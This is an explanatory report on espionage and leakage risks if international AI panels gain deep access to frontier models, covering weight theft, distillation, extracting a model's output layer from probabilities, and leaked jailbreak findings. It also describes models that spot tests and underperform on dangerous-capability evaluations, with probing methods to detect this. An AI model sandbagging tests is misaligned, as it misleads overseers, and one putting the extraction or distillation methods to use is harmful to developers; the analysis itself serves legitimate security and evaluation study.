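# Espionage and leakage risks of giving multinational panels access to frontier AI systems

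## What would an international AI panel be allowed to see?

An international AI panel is a body of experts from many countries, including rivals, that produces shared assessments of artificial intelligence for governments. The two main ones are a scientific panel that the United Nations set up in 2025 and the group behind the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government commissioned. Both work from published evidence. The most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, belong to a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, that publish only part of what they know. A panel could learn much more with deep access, which means access to things customers don't get: unreleased models, versions without safeguards, the internals of a model, or confidential documents. But someone on or around the panel might steal or leak what it saw.

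A panel that reads only public information depends on what developers choose to disclose. If it sees more, so do panel members who are nationals of states that compete over the technology and whose intelligence services have strong reasons to want it.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its preliminary report, published in July 2026, that developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems and that government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share. Because AI models, unlike drugs and aircraft, do not go through independent testing, the panel wrote that assurance of their safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It added that leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed internal risk thresholds, though no outsider verifies those thresholds. Its references on that point are two web pages by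 Anthropic, one of the developers.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel faults developers for assessing themselves, but bases its own claims about AI capabilities on evidence from developers and groups close to them, without explaining how it corrects for the source. The criticism is fair but incomplete, because the panel had little other evidence to use. Its mandate limits it to existing research, and outsiders can study a closed model only as far as the owner lets them.

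### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the panel in August 2025 through a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Secretary-General recommends 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in their personal capacity and do not represent their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Their task is to produce assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain.

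More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, members were selected for expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions, genders and levels of development. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the reviewers came from the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technologies office. None of these is a security agency, and neither the resolution nor the FAQ mentions security vetting.

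The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate objected to UN involvement in technologies that will decide "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". Ukraine abstained, and its delegate expressed "serious reservations" about the Russian member, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). He said the member held a managing role at a leading state-owned bank, which he called a potential conflict of interest, but he did not allege spying.

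The 40 members come from 37 countries. The two Americans listed on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page are Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a computational linguist at the University of Colorado Boulder. The two Chinese members are Haitao Song, whom the UN describes as linking technical innovation with high-level policymaking, and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs Zhejiang Lab.

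Members' nationalities are a poor guide to who would learn what the panel sees, though. Iran's member, Hoda Heidari, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. France's member works for Google DeepMind, one of Germany's members for Meta, Ethiopia's for Microsoft, Italy's for Salesforce, and Russia's for Sberbank. If OpenAI gave the panel a confidential document, employees of its commercial rivals would read it.

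The resolution's only screening rule covers conflicts of interest. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must continue to do so. This helps guard against biased findings, but it doesn't control where such a document, or any other information, goes after a meeting.

Some general UN law also applies. Panel members are UN "experts on mission", the legal status of people who work for the UN without being on its staff. *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002) requires such experts to promise to carry out their functions "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience", and each panel member has promised to take no instructions from any government. In *Information sensitivity, classification and handling* (2007), the Secretary-General set out a system for classifying secrets that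 others entrust to the UN. Its "strictly confidential" category is for material whose disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage to the UN or impede its work, whereas a developer that hands over test results is concerned about a different kind of damage.

There is a duty of discretion and a filing system, but the panel's founding resolution contains no rule for evidence that a developer supplies in confidence. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague text. Members could write their own confidentiality rules, and the UK has already urged them to agree on how they will use evidence and to publish the procedure. The General Assembly could also change the panel's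 terms at a review in 2027.

### The International AI Safety Report

The second body is less formal. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, chairs the report. He has ultimate responsibility for it, as the chair has had since the interim edition, the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024). An expert advisory panel advises him on the content. Its members are nominated by the 30 nations that the UK invited to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and by the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

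The July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice names Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as China's nominee, and Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce, as the American one. Several other nominees are also serving officials. A government or an organisation nominated each member of this panel, whereas the UN panel's experts serve, at least on paper, as individuals. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras is on both panels, and Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee to the British panel, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat.

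The evidence rule is much the same. The UK government says the report's purpose is to "analyse existing scientific research on AI capabilities and risks". The membership notice doesn't require advisers to hold a clearance or keep material confidential. It does make them responsible for sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries, which is harmless while everything in the report is public but would be an odd duty for people who had seen a developer's secrets.

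### A proposal, so far

As far as the public record shows, neither panel has had deep access and neither mandate provides for it, so the debate is about a proposal.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes in its report that a promising way to check a model for dishonesty requires readings from inside the model, and that outsiders can use it on a closed model "only if trusted evaluation organizations get deeper access". The panel does not ask for that access itself. It expects national security considerations to restrict access to the most powerful models.

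Deep access would also strain the panel's mandate. An unpublished test result might pass as "existing research", but a test the panel ran itself would be much harder to fit under those words. Publication would create another problem because the panel's reports go to all member states at the same time, so any evidence in them would reach every government. If the panel withheld the evidence, readers would have to take its conclusions on trust. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish the evidence it receives, summaries of its meetings and records of its deliberations. Those are sensible requests to a body whose independence is in question, but a developer would refuse to share secrets on those terms.

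### Three depths of access

People who test AI models commonly distinguish three depths of access, which one example can illustrate. The UN panel reviews growing evidence that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and that a model might then do worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities. Suppose a panel suspects this of a particular model.

With **black-box access**, testers can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. They can still check whether it behaves differently when a task looks like a test by writing the same task as an exam and as ordinary office work, then comparing the answers over many trials. A panel that only reads published results cannot do this because it cannot choose the prompts.

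**Grey-box access** adds some of the model's internals, or the ability to fine-tune it (train it a little further). This helps testers investigate whether a model scored low because it lacks an ability or because it is holding back, which look the same to a black-box tester. They can fine-tune the model on a few examples of the task, and if its score then jumps far beyond what so little training could teach, the ability was probably there already. Or they can record the model's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it works, and train a much simpler program to predict from them whether the model is being honest. Both methods provide evidence but not proof, because the fine-tuning may have taught more than the testers think and the simpler program makes mistakes.

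**White-box access** gives testers the full weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), the architecture and the training records. With these, they can investigate where the behaviour came from. The developer may have unintentionally rewarded the model for spotting tests, or the model may have picked up the habit from ordinary text. Fine-tuning and activations can reveal the habit, but testers would look for its cause in the records of what the developer trained the model on and what it rewarded. The cause matters to governments because a fault in one company's training is a smaller problem than a tendency that appears in every large model.

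These depths describe how far testers can look into a model, but don't specify which model. Black-box tests of a product on public sale need no special permission, while the same tests on an unreleased model, or on a version without safeguards, already count as deep access. Anyone can download and inspect the weights of some strong models, such as DeepSeek's R1 or the Qwen family from China, so a panel studying them lacks only the training records. The argument about deep access is therefore mostly about closed models, and how much each depth exposes depends on the secret in question.

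### What could get out

Three kinds of secret are at stake. The first is the **model weights**. Anyone with a copy, the code and enough hardware can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take the copy back. The UN panel says that when a model's weights are public, the developer cannot monitor its use and others can fine-tune the safeguards away. The same would be true of a stolen copy, although only the thief would have it.

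**Algorithmic secrets** are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better or more cheaply. Examples include a mixture of data that worked, the way a developer scored answers during training, or the failure of an expensive experiment that a competitor could now skip. Unlike weights, which are a very large file, an algorithmic secret may be only a few sentences, so an expert who understands it can remember it without copying anything. It is most valuable to an organisation that already has the chips and engineers to act on it.

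The last kind, the **hazardous capability finding**, is a test result or method that shows how a model can help cause serious harm, and that may itself help someone cause it. An attacker learns little from a bare statement that a model gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen, beyond which model to try. The full record, with the prompts that got past the safeguards and the answers that experts marked as correct, is close to a set of instructions. It would interest criminals and terrorists as well as states. But it is also the sort of evidence a panel most needs. The UN panel, for example, could not yet draw confident conclusions about how much AI helps non-state actors misuse chemistry and biology.

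Any of these can get out through espionage or leakage. **Espionage** is a deliberate effort to obtain a secret for a state or a competitor. **Leakage** is careless or unauthorised disclosure without such a plan. For example, a member might forward a draft to a colleague, talk too freely at a conference, or give a document to a journalist in the belief that the public ought to know. The two can overlap, as when a foreign service reads an honest member's badly protected email, but they call for different remedies. Background checks and limits on nationality are aimed at spies and will not stop a careless member. Preventing careless disclosure takes locked rooms, numbered copies and fewer readers.

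On that last count, the UN panel currently does the opposite. Bengio told the General Assembly in June 2026 that the panel's members had agreed unanimously that all of them should have full access to the drafts and meetings of all seven working groups (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). They held more than 60 virtual meetings in about three months. Their report lists a secretariat that includes three editors from the United Nations University and nine rapporteurs from five other UN bodies. For published evidence, this works well because more readers catch more mistakes. But a confidential test result handled the same way would be open to 40 members, and perhaps much of the staff, over video calls between many countries. If it leaked, finding the source would be nearly impossible.

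## Which secrets can leak through which kind of access?

A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has studied a version of this question, asking what can go wrong when a developer lets an outside company test a closed model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presents the taskforce's answer as a grid of access types and risks, with a severity rating in most cells.

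The ratings are expert opinion. The authors consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier developers, through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and some individual consultations. Google supported the project, and because it sells closed frontier models, it has an interest in how dangerous outside access looks. The authors say their views are not necessarily Google's, and they argue for more outside testing under better security. They call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, partly because developers disclose few incidents.

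Their scope is a bigger problem for an international panel. They cover access by testing companies and independent researchers, but not by government regulators or law enforcement. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* separates three groups that want access: governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity researchers. An international panel doesn't fit well into any of these groups, since some of its members are independent scientists and others are government-nominated officials. Hurel and colleagues list state-sponsored attackers under every risk except accidents. But their remedies assume a legitimate tester, bound by a contract, whose access someone else might abuse, whereas on a panel that includes rival states, a member might be the attacker.

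### The risks and their ratings

The authors name seven risks. Model theft means getting a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which is training another model on its outputs. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a developer built a model to build a similar one. Model manipulation means altering the model, for instance by planting a hidden flaw, and the change affects everyone who later uses that copy. A jailbreak gets past the model's safeguards through the wording of the input, without changing the model. Accidental exposure can happen without an adversary. Credential compromise (a stolen login) and access persistence (a login that still works after testing ends) make the other risks worse. The authors also list weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome.

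They count six types of access in one part of the text and seven in another, but the grid has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. A dash marks a pairing they consider not applicable.

| Access to | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
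| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, reading | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, changing | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration and settings | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
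| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing hardware | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

"High" means that the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps noticeably, and "low" means that it helps only slightly or indirectly. The ratings don't measure how bad the result would be, so a "low" under weaponisation could matter more than a "high" under accidental exposure.

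Hurel and colleagues rank the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access overall, and queries and evaluation results as the least risky. That ranking suits a testing company better than a panel. If a panel fine-tunes a separate copy that the developer later deletes, tampering with that copy harms no other user. The larger risk with a panel is what its members learn and take home, and that risk differs greatly among the three kinds of secret.

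### Copying the weights

Take a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. Its weights fill about 1.05 terabytes. Now suppose that 50 experts can only send it prompts and read the answers, and that each of them draws a million tokens a day. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word, and takes up about four bytes.) A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, so an expert who used the whole allowance would be running automated tests and reading only a sample. Together the experts take out:

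50 × 1,000,000 × 4 bytes = 200 megabytes a day

At that rate they need 5,250 days, or about 14 years, to move as many bytes as the weights contain.

Even then they wouldn't have the model, because ordinary answers don't contain weights. The figure is more useful for a worse case, in which someone has broken into the server and smuggles the weights out disguised as answers. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, or two bytes, so this theft would take even longer, about 28 years. Rounding the weights to half a byte each would bring that back to 14 years, but would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

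This estimate depends on the cap. If each expert could draw a hundred million tokens a day, the same 1.05 terabytes would take under eight weeks. The cap doesn't apply to someone with direct read access to the files, who could copy them over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in less than two and a half hours and fit them on a portable drive.

Approving a panel's members would not by itself protect a model's weights, because approved outsiders have let weights leak before. Hurel and colleagues report that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023 without adequate restrictions, and that the full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. They classify this as accidental exposure by Meta.

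Grey-box access is harder to classify, because some of the data testers ask for is bulky. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer produces 10,000 activations per token, at two bytes each. Each token then produces two megabytes of activations, compared with four bytes of text. If the 50 experts each exported all the activations for just 10,000 tokens a day, they would take out a terabyte daily. A data limit high enough to allow this would also allow the weights to be taken out in about a day. A limit on volume therefore works well for text but badly for research on a model's internals, unless the researchers do their analysis on the developer's machines.

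### Working out part of a model from its outputs

An attacker can also obtain some weights without copying any file. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that they could use linear algebra to steal part of a production language model. Hurel and colleagues cite this result among their evidence.

At its last step, a language model has an internal list of numbers, h, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

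z = W h

Suppose a model scores every possible next token by multiplying its final hidden vector h by a weight matrix W, where h has 4,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Each prompt then produces a list of 100,000 scores, but these lists can vary in only 4,000 independent directions, because every score is computed from h. An attacker who collects more than 4,000 lists can count the independent directions and so learn the model's width, which developers often keep private. The lists also reveal W, up to an unknown mixing of its columns. The attacker doesn't need the raw scores, because the logarithms of the output probabilities differ from them only by a constant within each list.

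In this example W has 400 million entries, or about 0.04 per cent of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters. Extracting it would be a theft of weights, but would yield far too few to run the model. The attack also needs detailed output probabilities, and is far more expensive if the provider returns only text. Giving a panel grey-box access might reintroduce the weakness, because Hurel and colleagues include output probabilities at that level. A competitor would mostly learn a fact about the model's design, so the attack is closer to leaking an algorithmic secret than to stealing a model.

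### Distillation

A competitor may not need the weights if it can copy enough of what the model does. In distillation, engineers write many prompts, collect a strong model's answers, and train a weaker model to produce similar ones. They can also have the strong model grade the weaker model's answers and train the weaker model on the grades. The weaker model then resembles the strong one mainly on the kinds of task the prompts covered. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model against the owner's terms is disputed.

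In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on China, accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling its models. The memo described "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee. Later that month Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but it said the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and that new accounts replaced the ones it banned.

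In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba in a letter to two senators, which Tom's Hardware describes in *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. According to Lawfare, it also warned that distillation would help Chinese companies reach advanced hacking capabilities sooner.

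The US government has taken the developers' side. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, blamed mostly China-based actors for the campaigns. In a September advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The security news site CyberInsider reports that the advisory counted billions of tokens and millions of requests since at least late 2024.

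The accused companies have said little in public. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had replied when TechInformed covered the story. Liu (2026) reported in CNN's *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* that DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's memo either. Alibaba did not answer the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, the newspaper's reporters Chen and Zhang (2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a standard industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is standard, as Anthropic agrees, but that doesn't answer the charge about fake accounts.

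China's government has denied the accusations. Its Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). TechRadar reports that China's embassy in Washington said Beijing takes protecting intellectual property seriously.

The counts come from Anthropic, which made the accusations. It says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, other companies that saw the same actors, but outsiders can't check its logs. It also uses the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported. More importantly for judging the danger, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the distilled models improved.

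### What 50 experts could collect

Still, the counts give a rough idea of how much text companies think is worth collecting. The 50 experts in the earlier example draw 50 million tokens a day, so they reach a billion tokens in 20 days, which is close to the scale described in the American advisory.

A comparison with Anthropic's figures depends on the assumed length of an exchange. At 1,000 tokens each, the experts could complete 50,000 exchanges a day. Coding sessions can run much longer, in which case the experts would need more time than the table shows. The table's first three rows come from Anthropic's February post, the fourth from its June letter, and the rest from EconoTimes's account of its September report.

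| Company accused | Period | Exchanges | Time for 50 experts to collect as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 | 3 days |
| Moonshot | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 68 days |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million | 260 days |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 19 months |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 8 years |
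| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 15 months |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 8 months |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 68 days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 8 days |

A cap that protects the weights can be far too loose to prevent distillation. The cap that would make copying the weights take 14 years would let the panel equal DeepSeek's February total in three days, though the panel could not match Alibaba's alleged total in any useful time.

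The number of dishonest experts matters. One alone could collect 1,000 exchanges a day, and at that rate would need 150 days to match DeepSeek's February count and more than four centuries to match Alibaba's larger one. But the fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's February post averaged only about 700 exchanges each in total. A single expert with an approved account could exceed that in a day without looking suspicious, because testing normally involves heavy automated use.

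Most test prompts would also make poor training data. According to Anthropic, the February campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and using software tools, whereas a panel would spend much of its time testing whether a model is honest or helps with dangerous tasks. A spy could add other prompts, but the record of an honest panel's work would be less useful to a competitor than its size suggests.

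The panel would have newer material. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If that is right, outputs from an unreleased model would be even more valuable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that only one of the misuse cases it covers, a distillation case, involved the company's most capable models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class.

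Grey-box access would include a model's raw reasoning, the text it produces before it answers, as Hurel and colleagues define it. A panel would have a good reason to read this text, since it may show a model deciding to behave differently during a test. But it is also some of the best text for training a competing model, and the alleged distillers had to work to get it. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

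### Algorithmic secrets

Limiting how many bytes can leave doesn't protect algorithmic secrets, because they can be very short. A 40-word note, about 250 bytes, could record which of two training methods worked at large scale, how much computing it saved, and at what point the other one failed. The 50 experts' daily allowance would hold 800,000 such notes, and a spy needs to take out only one. No limit that still allows people to read test results could stop that, and an expert could simply memorize the note anyway.

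Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of capability reconstruction as "low" for queries, because a model's answers reveal little about how its developer made it. Access to the internals is "medium" because it exposes the architecture. Access to training data is "high" because, as they write in their grid, the methods and data pipelines "are the blueprint". Evaluation results are "medium" because a series of them shows which abilities a developer is working on and how quickly those abilities are improving.

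A leak of this kind needn't involve a model. Hurel and colleagues mention a contractor that left open a folder of guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's AI. There is no evidence that anyone misused it. But a competitor can read a list of sources in a few minutes, and a panel member could learn as much from one slide or an engineer's answer to a question.

Ideas alone are rarely enough to train a frontier model. Training also takes a great deal of code, many small settings and engineers who know what to do when a run goes wrong. Most of that won't fit into anyone's memory, so a panel member probably couldn't bring home a complete recipe. But remembered ideas could still help a competitor that already has the engineers and the chips, and may lack only the knowledge of which approach works.

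Honest members can also leak secrets unintentionally. A scientist who has seen a competitor's training records can't unlearn them when she returns to her own laboratory, and she may later use an idea without remembering where it came from. The UN panel includes employees of several AI developers, so this could happen without any state being involved.

The panel's conclusions could also reveal algorithmic secrets, because the evidence that would make white-box access most valuable is often itself a secret. If the panel investigates why a model behaves differently during tests and finds that the cause is how the developer scored answers in training, it has to describe the scoring to explain the fault. A vaguer statement would protect the developer but give other governments no way to check whether their own companies' models have the same fault.

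### Hazardous capability findings

Hurel and colleagues rate queries, the shallowest form of access, "high" for jailbreaks, because a tester needs only prompts and answers to find a way past the safeguards. A black-box panel could therefore gain dangerous knowledge even if it could not steal the weights.

A method of drawing out a dangerous ability can be as sensitive as the model itself. Suppose a commercial model with millions of users could help with a serious attack, but its safeguards stop nearly everyone who tries. If a method of getting past those safeguards leaks, anyone with an account can use it until the developer blocks it. Someone who steals the model's weights must first find the hardware to run them. In the short term, the leaked method could therefore give the ability to many more people than the stolen weights would.

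A method for bypassing an unreleased model's safeguards may also work on models that outsiders can use. Hurel and colleagues cite two general reasons why safeguards fail: a model's training to be helpful can conflict with its training to be safe, and its general knowledge can extend to situations that its safety training never covered. Neither problem is specific to one company's models, so a method that exploits either could also work on a competitor's product or on a model whose weights anyone can download. If the weights are downloadable, the developer can't repair the copies people already have.

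An attacker can use some test findings without access to the model. A test of hacking ability may turn up a real flaw in widely used software, which an attacker who has the description can exploit by hand. A test of chemical or biological knowledge may produce an answer that experts have marked as correct. The marking may be the valuable part, because a reader can use it to decide which of many plausible answers to trust.

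The RUSI grid is least reassuring on evaluation data and results, which it places among the least risky kinds of access and rates "low" for weaponisation, although it rates accidental exposure "high". The low rating may be reasonable for a typical evaluation, which might record how often a model refuses a request, but it is a poor guide to the risk from a file on the most dangerous thing a frontier model can do. The RUSI paper recognises part of the problem, warning that results can reveal known weaknesses and that a developer's threat models, its written accounts of how an attack might happen, could help attackers choose targets.

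Findings differ in how sensitive they are and how long they stay sensitive. A breakdown of scores by task shows which steps an attacker would still have to manage alone. Prompts and methods that exploit a weakness are more dangerous, but they lose much of their value once the developer fixes the weakness, which is often possible. Correct answers about how to cause harm stay useful to an attacker even after a software update, because the underlying chemistry doesn't change.

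### Depth of access and kind of secret

The table combines the RUSI ratings with the arithmetic above. It has a fourth row because a developer could show a panel confidential documents without giving it any access to the model.

| Access | Model weights | Algorithmic secrets | Hazardous capability findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box: outputs only | No practical way to copy them under a strict cap, though distillation can reproduce some abilities | Little | Serious risk, because prompts alone can produce them |
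| Grey-box: some internals or fine-tuning | Output probabilities can expose a small part, and exporting activations may require a data limit too loose to protect the rest | Some, including the model's width and its raw reasoning | Greater risk, because fine-tuning can remove safeguards |
| White-box: weights, architecture and training records | The whole model within hours, if testers can copy files | Most of them, and a member can carry the useful part in memory | As with grey-box access, plus whatever the training records reveal about dangerous abilities |
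| Confidential documents only | None | High risk if the documents describe training | High risk if they contain methods, prompts or correct answers |

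## How much would a panel add to the spying risk that already exists?

A developer's secrets are already at risk without a panel. Employees can copy them, hackers can break in, contractors can lose them, and competitors can distill a model once it is on sale. Only the risk a panel adds should therefore count against it. That depends on how easily a state could use the panel to get the secrets and how well they are protected elsewhere.

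### Four ways to use a panel

The simplest way to use a panel for spying is through a willing member, who might act for money, out of loyalty, or in the hope of a better job at home. Such a member doesn't have to break into anything, because asking developers' engineers detailed questions is part of the job. That also makes a spy hard to tell apart from a conscientious scientist.

A state could also coerce a member by threatening her career, her laboratory's funding or a relative. Living abroad offers limited protection, because a scientist who emigrated years ago may still have parents in the country she left. Concern about China usually centres on its National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. American officials often read that as a duty to spy on request. Chinese officials deny that it obliges anyone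 to break other countries' laws, and the text calls for cooperation "in accordance with law". The dispute makes little difference to a panel, because an intelligence service that wanted a member's notes could threaten her funding whatever the law means, and she would be unlikely to test her reading of it in court. Governments without such a law can apply the same pressure.

The third route, hacking a member's laptop or account, works even when the member is loyal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports the findings of a July 2025 meeting of about 50 specialists in Washington. Participants said that criminals and state-backed hackers still rely mainly on phishing, stolen passwords and known software flaws, because these keep working. The UN panel's membership is public, so an attacker already knows whom to target. All 40 members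 can read every draft, so the attacker can get the drafts by hacking only the least careful member.

Finally, a state could break into the secretariat or recruit someone who works there. The secretariat keeps the files even when the panel's members change. If several developers had sent it confidential documents, one administrator's password might give access to all of them.

Every government with an intelligence service could try these routes, and every member's nationality worries some other government. The American debate is mostly about China, but US agencies have the same reasons to want an unreleased Chinese model. They may not need to recruit anyone, because American companies run much of the email, cloud storage and video calling that scientists use, and US law lets the government require them to hand over a foreign target's messages. A Chinese developer could therefore reasonably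 worry more about the panel's video calls than about its two American members.

Chinese developers also have more secrets to protect than they did a year ago. Luz Ding and Mark Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without the weights. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the use abroad of models that officials consider "world-leading". A panel that asked for deep access in both countries would probably face the same objection in each.

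### What Linwei Ding took from Google

A court case shows how much one employee can take without any panel. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer Google hired in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train a large model, but they didn't include model weights.

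While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another, Zhisuan. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan said that it had experience with Google's computing platform and that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that an intern used Ding's Google identification card to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting the company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

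In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence about what Ding intended or knew, but upheld the trade-secret counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

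The judge's order covered what Ding knew while he was copying the files, but one of the prosecutors' main pieces of evidence, his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, dates from late 2023, months after the copying ended. The ruling also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what Ding had done. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

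In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

How much China gained is unclear. Ding's lawyer told the jury that "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). But the case shows how hard it is to stop an insider. Ding took 2,000 pages from one of the world's largest technology companies over most of a year, using methods a judge called feeble. A trained agent could presumably do at least as well.

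The Ding case also bears on how a panel could police its members. Prosecutors had search powers, Google's records and an 11-day trial, and still couldn't convince the judge that Ding was working for a government rather than for himself. A panel would have none of these, so a rule that expelled members for spying would be nearly useless. A rule against copying files would at least be enforceable.

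### Contractors and outside testers

Developers also share secrets with suppliers, who can be hacked. Mercor, a startup that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, reported in April that Mercor had confirmed a breach after hackers tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program.

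The data stolen from Mercor may have included AI companies' training methods, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. A panel's secretariat would be in a position similar to Mercor's. Mercor held material from several competing developers, so a single attack put all of them at risk, and the weak point was third-party software.

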